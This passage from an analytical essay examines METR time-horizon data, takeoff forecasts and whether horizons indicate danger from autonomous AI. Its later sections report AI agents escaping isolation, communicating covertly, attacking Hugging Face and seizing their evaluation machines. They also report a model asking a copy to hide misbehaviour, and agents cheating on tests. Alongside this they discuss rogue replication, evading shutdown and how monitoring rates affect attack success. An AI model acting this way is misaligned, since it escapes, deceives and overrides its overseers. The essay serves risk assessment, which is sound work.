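The 20 months since *AI 2027* came out don't settle whether horizons are growing faster than exponentially. The horizon took about 20 months to grow from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in early November 2026. It would have taken 24 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, and 19 months under the 10% rule. Superexponential growth therefore fits better if the 40-hour figure is right, but METR's longest tasks rely on estimated human times. If the true horizon was 20 hours, the growth would have taken 19 months with the constant doubling time and 16 or 17 under the 10% rule, so the exponential fits better.

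Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the two curves continue like this:

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| May 2028 | 1,300 hours | 3,800 hours |
| November 2028 | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |
| November 2029 | 41,000 hours | Infinite |

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The gap between the curves doesn't reach that factor until spring 2028. By then both horizons would be at least half a working year, and METR already struggles to time people on week-long tasks.

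Two other tests could give an answer sooner. One is to compare horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project expects to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. If long tasks need fewer new skills, each doubling should take fewer points, perhaps three and a half by the time the horizon is 12 times as long. If AI is only speeding up research, the index and the horizon should both rise faster, but the number of points per doubling should stay the same. The comparison would distinguish two causes of acceleration that look identical on a chart of horizons against dates.

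The other test is whether success still falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 200-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete 93% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of 40-hour tasks. If it completed about 90% of both, the curve would be flattening as an infinite horizon requires. Researchers can still time people on tasks of those lengths, and METR's trend reaches a 200-hour horizon in July 2027. Telling the two cases apart would take roughly 100 tasks of each length. At HCAST pay rates, with half of all attempts succeeding, getting three successful completions by people of each 40-hour task would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million in total.

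## How are horizons turned into forecasts of takeoff?

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster has to add three assumptions: how fast the horizon will grow, how long it must be for AI to reach some milestone, and how much shorter horizons are on real work than on tests. With a current horizon H, a constant doubling time T, a required horizon R and a gap of g between tests and real work, the wait is

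wait = T × log₂(gR/H)

Suppose agents have a 10-hour horizon on tests, and it doubles every four months. If a milestone requires a 160-hour horizon on real work, where horizons are half as long as on tests, the test horizon has to reach 320 hours. That is a 32-fold increase, which takes five doublings, or 20 months.

METR measures the current horizon and the doubling time, though not precisely. The required horizon and the gap are mostly a matter of judgement.

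### Estimating a horizon that nobody has measured

Many forecasts use the 80% horizon, which METR hasn't measured directly for the newest models. Forecasters can estimate it with the rule of thumb that Naam uses, a doubling of the 80% horizon for about every five points on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If a tested model has a horizon H₀ and a score E₀, a model with a score of E should have a horizon of

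H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

A model ten points higher would have a horizon four times as long. In August 2026 the frontier was gaining about 15 points a year, which under this rule means the horizon doubles every four months. That matches most direct estimates, but the match is weak evidence for the rule because forecasters derived the rule from METR's horizons.

The conversion assumes that the past relation still holds for models beyond the range of METR's test. For a model 15 points above the last one METR measured, the rule of one doubling every five points gives a horizon eight times as long. The horizon would be 13 times as long if a doubling takes four points, and less than six times as long if it takes six points.

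It also assumes that one score can represent every skill. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Converting the overall scores makes Astra's horizon about a third longer than Fable's, while converting the software scores makes Fable's about 50% longer than Astra's. The software comparison may be more accurate because METR's tasks are mostly software, but the five-point rule is for overall scores.

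Epoch AI also revises the scale itself. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of estimating the scores and their uncertainty. The five-point rule may not fit the new scores, so it is worth checking before applying it to them.

### One forecast, worked twice

Naam's conversion gave an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours for agents as capable as OpenAI's in October 2026. The table starts from nine hours on 1 November and shows when the horizon would reach each of two required lengths, one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours).

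| Assumptions | One month required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, no gap | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| Doubling every 2.1 months, no gap | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| Doubling every 4.9 months, no gap | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, real horizons 3 times shorter | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, real horizons 33 times shorter | August 2029 | September 2030 |

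The doubling times are METR's November estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval. Requiring a one-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the first forecast by 13 months. The choice of doubling time moves the one-month forecast by about a year and the one-year forecast by almost two years, because reaching the longer horizon takes nearly eight doublings instead of four. The larger gap adds a year and a half to either forecast.

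The date therefore depends most on the doubling time if the requirement is one year, and most on the gap if it is one month. An error in the current horizon matters less, since doubling or halving that horizon moves every date by only 3.6 months.

The two gaps in the table come from people who disagree about how well tests represent real work. The 33-fold gap is Naam's figure for OpenAI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a factor of only two or three, and sees no sign that it is growing quickly. It also estimates that horizons are about 20 times *longer* than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Its author had previously expected a factor of four.

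OpenAI's success rates for October imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on real research tasks, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. This 16- to 18-fold gap is much larger than Redwood's, though part of it probably comes from estimating how long tasks take insiders rather than newcomers. If the gap is also widening, as Naam argues, a fixed adjustment is not enough, and the forecast must use a longer doubling time.

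### How long a horizon does an automated coder need?

The AI Futures Project's main milestone for coding is the automated coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. Its measured 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, and if an agent with that horizon is already so useful, replacing the engineers may take a shorter horizon than he had thought.

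The same update shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. If the time horizon starts at 70 minutes in February 2026 and grows with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's new requirement alone moves the automated coder's arrival about nine months earlier, and his new doubling time alone moves it 18 months earlier. With both changes, it arrives in September 2029. His published median was earlier, in mid-2028, because the project's model also allows for doublings getting easier and AI speeding up research.

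Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the forecast's new data points, supported the shorter doubling time, and lowered the requirement. If METR overestimated the model's horizon, the first two changes went too far in the same direction, but the lower requirement depended more on people's experience of using the model.

Cotra suggests that even a one-year horizon may be more than is needed. In a March 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that longer human work is easier to divide, which resembles the AI Futures Project's point that people tackle long projects one stage at a time. In the extreme case, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

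She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that grasp might be a two-month task. The required horizon for the project would then be about two months, much closer to the one-month column than to the one-year column.

A more direct approach would be to ask companies what they would give up to keep their AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A company reaches the automated coder milestone when it would give up all its engineers. The question is hypothetical, but repeating it every few months would show how close the company is to that milestone without anyone having to guess the required horizon.

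### Replacing the horizon

By August the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to depend on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the method serviceable but list two "huge weaknesses". The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow, which can change the forecast date enormously.

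Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

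The required uplift is less uncertain than the required horizon. It is 32 in the full model instead of 20, which delays the forecast date by less than four months. But the current uplift is harder to measure than a horizon. It averaged 4 in Anthropic's April survey and was 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's follow-up study of developers, which probably understates the gain. If the true value was 1.2, the forecast date is a year later, in May 2029.

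The project also extrapolates from revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

### From April to November

At the end of 2025, the project moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

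| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company would rather rely on a superhuman AI researcher alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone, so the table understates how far the forecasts moved. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

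Their main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Their simple extrapolations all use measures other than time horizons. One extends the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends employees' estimates of how much more productive AI makes them, and gives mid-2028.

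They also reran their earlier model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is the least convincing of these dates, because futures that match such an unlikely observation may do so for the wrong reasons. When they also required a more modest speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They could not firmly establish why their original model had been wrong.

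The November forecast is hard to reconcile with a one-year required horizon. For horizons to grow from nine hours to a working year by the end of 2027, they would have to double every 1.8 months, faster than any rate in METR's confidence interval. Reaching a one-month horizon by then would require doubling every 3.3 months, which is close to METR's estimate. For the forecast to be right, either horizons must soon grow much faster, or AI must be able to take over research with a much shorter horizon than Kokotajlo required in April.

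Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and asks whether they should react so strongly to a few points on Anthropic's chart.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing from METR's assessment that if AI doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more.

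Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

She gives researchers' labour and experiment compute equal weight, so software progress rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. The required increase in labour grows over time because the easiest ideas are found first. She guesses that it is now about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes.

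If better AI speeds up researchers even more, and they then build better AI sooner, progress could keep accelerating. In Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of this acceleration, AI reaches superintelligence within a year.

Her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic employees reported, but METR itself treats those answers as very weak evidence. Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, in which case a much smaller uplift would be enough.

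Ideas also get harder to find, which counts against her conclusion. By her account, the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at double its old rate. Progress accelerates only if AI improves researchers' output faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and a single year of faster progress can't show that AI will keep doing so.

Outsiders can't check the starting point either, because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Cotra did not see the unredacted version, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and reports that most people in AI safety still expect the most extreme risks to be years away, not months. Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

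### How good have horizon forecasts been?

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how fast an extrapolation can go out of date. The best measured 50% horizon was then about five hours. Doubling a little less than twice a year would have brought it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

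Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, one doubling short of Cotra's median forecast for December, which was still ten months away. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours. She raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

That correction may have gone too far. Extending the estimate of about 40 hours in early November at METR's latest growth rate gives 57 hours at the end of the year. That is above the 80th percentile of her first forecast but well below her second forecast. METR's estimates for long tasks are so uncertain that her second forecast could still be right.

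*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made a more ambitious prediction. According to Naam, its chart predicted that AI would by now complete tasks several months long, on a scale like METR's. An 80% horizon of nine hours is at least five doublings short of that. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later, so the chart was never their central forecast.

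The simpler growth curves behind the scenario did better. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that grows to about five and a half hours by November 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it grows to 12 hours. Naam's nine hours falls between the two. The scenario's much longer horizons came from additional acceleration.

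The project has also graded the scenario as a whole. In April it estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised the estimate to 70 to 90%. Second Thoughts reasonably objects that the April grade came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The project's own estimate of AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's defenders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

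Some forecasts were too slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that the 80% horizon would reach one month by the start of 2028. Growing from the nine-hour estimate at METR's latest rate, the horizon would reach one month in February 2028, so reaching it by the start of that year now looks roughly as likely as not.

### Would the chart show a fast takeoff in time?

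In a slow takeoff, horizons would keep doubling every few months, or the doubling time would lengthen as spending on compute levelled off. In a fast takeoff, the doubling time would shrink as AI took over more of the research. But the two trends could look almost identical before the doubling time began to change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts that progress will look roughly exponential until AI comes close to an automated coder, and only then accelerate.

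The chart also doesn't show the horizon at which takeoff would begin. At the same growth rate, the forecast start is 13 months earlier if the required horizon is one month rather than one year.

Suppose a company's best internal model has a 40-hour horizon when the doubling time suddenly drops from 3.6 months to 1.8. If a measured horizon can be wrong by a factor of 2.3, it takes more than four months to distinguish the new trend from the old one. If the company also waits three months before releasing each model, and testing takes a few weeks, the change shows up on the public chart after about eight months. By then the best internal model has a horizon of almost 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

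The release delay has already mattered, since Anthropic's acceleration became clear only with its unreleased models, as Zvi noted.

Eight months could be too long to wait. Halstead forecast the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for steps that his model leaves out. In a takeoff that short, a chart of public AI models might not bend upwards until the takeoff was over.

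Forecasters can get earlier warning by writing down in advance what each forecast implies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", and describes the company's lack of intermediate predictions as unfortunate. If powerful AI needs a one-year horizon, for example, the horizon would have to double about every two weeks to grow from nine hours in November 2026 to a year by March 2027. Companies could check such a prediction on their internal models every month, long before its final date.

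## Do horizons track the danger from autonomous AI?

A short time horizon is good evidence that an AI agent can't cause a disaster by itself, because large disasters seem to need long chains of skilled work. A long horizon doesn't show that an agent is dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the agent tends to do, what it has access to, how closely people watch it and how many copies work together. In 2025 METR could reassure people by pointing to short horizons. By late 2026 horizons had grown beyond the length METR had judged too short for catastrophe, and evaluators relied more on other evidence.

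### Ruling out harm with a short horizon

To survive on the internet against its developer's wishes, an agent would have to rent or break into computers, find money to pay for them, hide from investigators and fix whatever went wrong. That might take a skilled team months. An agent that usually fails at day-long tasks should almost always fail at a project that long. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, which are much harder to test than its abilities.

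In a comment on the US AI Action Plan, METR listed long-horizon autonomy among the capabilities that amplify risks from AI, along with automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control.

METR relied on horizons in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. The report covered sabotage by AI models at AI companies, along with two threats that METR sees as precursors to an AI takeover:

- AI R&D automation: AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion.
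- Rogue replication: AI can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut it down.

METR found that neither precursor was likely to result from models that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 improved on o3.

In November 2025 METR assessed the same two precursors for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. To find a worst case for the next six months, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It then projected the horizon forward using a range of plausible growth rates and took the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most other ways of extending the trend to give horizons below 20 hours. It judged even 20 hours too short for either threat, but did not say what length would be enough.

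METR reasoned that speeding up research tenfold would leave people almost no time to check the AI's work. Reviewing and correcting code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas, so the AI would have to work nearly unsupervised. METR expected the agents in its projection to fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, which is too often for them to work with so little supervision. To replicate, an agent would have to do more complicated work while police and fraud investigators were looking for it.

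METR also had to assume that agents do no better in the real world than on its tests. It pointed out that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

Finally, the model must not have been hiding its abilities. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to disguise misaligned reasoning, and METR accepted these statements without verifying them. METR also checked 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered failing on purpose. METR (2025) first used such a checklist of assurances for GPT-5, and warned that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

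METR said it trusted the result partly because the model was probably too unreliable to mislead it without leaving evidence, since the model's 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. This reason weakens as horizons grow, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to make its horizon look short.

### After the 20-hour limit

The projection covered only OpenAI's models and held up fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if its cheating counts as failure. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, and estimates for the best models of November were around 40 hours, twice the length that METR had judged too short.

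At a 40-hour horizon, METR's 2025 argument can no longer rule out either threat, but that doesn't mean either has arrived. Cotra guesses that AI has multiplied research labour at Anthropic about tenfold, which would put the company near METR's threshold for research automation, though other researchers' estimates are much lower.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still considered capability a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control than alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want). It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR no longer relied on the horizon for this judgement because cheating had made the measurement unreliable.

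### When one success is enough

An agent that usually fails can still do harm if it can keep trying. Suppose a break-in would take a skilled person 320 hours, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours. The table shows its chances under the three success curves that researchers have tried on METR's data.

| Curve | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 50 | Attempts for an even chance |
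|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.0015% | 0.08% | 45,000 |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 2.6% | 73% | 27 |
| Logistic curve (β = 0.6) | 8.3% | 99% | 8 |

The horizon is 20 hours in every row, but the attack is nearly impossible or nearly certain depending on the row. METR can't tell which row is right because it has no 320-hour tasks to check against.

The table also assumes that attempts are independent. Agents fail some tasks no matter how often they try, so repeated attacks on one well-protected target would succeed less often than the table suggests. But an attacker can choose among thousands of targets and needs only one with a weakness the agent can find.

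Failed attacks also attract attention. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent caught and stopped, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 8.3%, the agent eventually succeeds 64% of the time if defenders catch one failure in 20, but only 15% of the time if they catch half. If defenders still caught only one in 20, the agent's horizon would have to be about an hour and a half, instead of 20 hours, to bring its success rate down to 15%. Better monitoring can therefore offset several doublings of the horizon.

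Replication requires repeated success, but some copies can fail. If each copy of an agent can try ten times to set up another before someone shuts it down, the number of copies grows as long as more than one attempt in ten succeeds. On the logistic curve, an agent with a 20-hour horizon has a one-in-ten chance of completing a job of about 250 hours. If defenders shut each copy down after three attempts, more than a third of attempts must succeed, which limits the agent to jobs under about 45 hours. The horizon at which replication becomes a threat therefore depends on how quickly people find and stop the copies.

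An AI can cause some harms without completing a long task. METR would count trying to exploit a known weakness in 10,000 servers as a short task done 10,000 times, so an agent with a ten-minute horizon might be able to do it.

### Horizons for hacking

Hacking is a useful test of the argument because researchers have measured horizons for it directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

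AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) converts results like these into time horizons. In its tasks, the agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time of the cyber horizon |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months |
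| February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| After Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Unclear, but both models were well above the earlier trends |

The November figure applies to both the 50% and 80% horizons, and the February figure applies to the 80% horizon since late 2024. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out. AISI doesn't know whether the two newest models reflect a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

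The jump to Claude Mythos Preview was large. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that model was typical of the best at the time, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have produced a horizon of about 45 minutes by the end of April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take people eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. The model failed so rarely that AISI can't estimate its horizon. Six tasks are also a small sample, and few of the completion times come from people who did the tasks.

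These horizons are better for following a trend than for ruling out danger. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, while METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million. Without its limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the newest models because they succeed too often. A real attacker could use more tokens, so the agents' true horizons are longer than the published ones.

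Hacking also casts doubt on METR's assumption that tests exaggerate what agents can do in the real world. Redwood Research estimated horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Parts of hacking are also easy to check. For example, an attacker can test a stolen password by trying to log in.

#### The simulated networks

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

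If the 32 steps were independent, completing them all 60% of the time would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step. That is strong evidence that the model can sustain a long attack, but ten attempts are too few to show that it is better than GPT-5.5.

The ranges leave out two difficult parts of a real attack, gaining access to the network and evading its defenders. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. The difficulty of evading defenders was also a main reason METR thought rogue replication was out of reach in 2025, so success on an undefended range doesn't contradict METR's conclusion.

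### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent's ability to do harm is only part of the danger. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside AI companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the assessment's findings cover means, motive and opportunity. A time horizon measures part of an agent's means, but not its motive or opportunity.

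An incident in July 2026 involved all three. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days, and hundreds of agents eventually joined. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

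METR's horizons describe one agent working alone, and a coordinated group can achieve far more. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an agent has a 20% chance of getting through each. A lone agent completes the attack 0.16% of the time. If 100 agents try separately, there is about a 15% chance that at least one succeeds. If they share every password and weakness they find, each stage needs only one success among the 100, and the attack almost always works. Real agents' attempts would be less independent than this, but the example shows how a group can finish a task far beyond any member's horizon.

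Limits on agents also work differently in horizon tests than in real work. METR scores a run as a failure if the agent breaks the test's rules. An agent that gets the answers by hacking therefore has a shorter horizon than one that solves the same tasks honestly, though it may be more dangerous. In real work, an agent may have only a vague idea of what is off limits, and nothing may stop it from crossing those limits. AI as Normal Technology reports other cases in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on doing so.

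Many AI safety researchers see the incident as a failure of alignment that will become more dangerous as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while many security professionals blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology agrees that the company's protections were inadequate and argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. If so, the same agents with the same horizons would have done no harm in a better-secured environment. But the essay warns that controls will keep working only if companies invest in them as agents improve.

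Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback, draws a darker conclusion. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. The agents even took control of the computers running their evaluation. They mainly lacked an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. A longer horizon would not give agents either of these, so the comparison supports testing agents' goals as well as their abilities.

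Christiano thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Mother Jones describes the view that this could happen within six months as an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for when it could happen, because it doesn't show how agents would fare against a government trying to stop them.

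### What evaluators do now

METR now recommends examining three things inside AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists them:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour.
- Control: whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- AI R&D acceleration: how much automation is speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities.

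Horizons can contribute to the last of these and, less directly, to the question of control. METR has also tested controls directly. In March 2026, for example, it published the results of an exercise in which it attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how the role of capability tests has changed. Before Anthropic released the model in September, METR (2026) asked whether using it would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and tested the model on five tasks, including a cheaper version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

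Five tasks are too few to estimate a horizon; METR's TH1.1 suite has 228. They can still show whether a model makes progress on difficult research problems, which is closer to what METR wanted to know. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether it crossed any of Anthropic's risk thresholds. METR was not paid for the evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

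Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. Anthropic describes the external tests as consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

The two findings can both be true, because METR attributes only part of the doubling to AI and its data extend to late October. But a short test of one model could hardly have revealed the change in pace, which METR found only through its 11-week review inside the company. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected.

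According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good addition because an agent can't pass them honestly, so testers can see whether it admits failure or cheats. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse.

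In other tests, the model ran as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its danger therefore depends partly on who is using it and which safeguards are on, neither of which affects its horizon.

A model that appears to behave well in a test may also just have learned to avoid detection. METR raised this worry after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that evaluators can't rely on ordinary pre-release tests to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and that they need deep access to the company's internal systems.

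Companies still decide how much access to give. Anthropic has promised six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, but Mother Jones notes that this is far from the independence required of bank examiners. People with the right skills are also scarce. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. The investigation at Anthropic took four METR researchers 11 weeks. Doing the same twice a year at each of five companies would take nine or ten full-time researchers, about a third of METR's staff.
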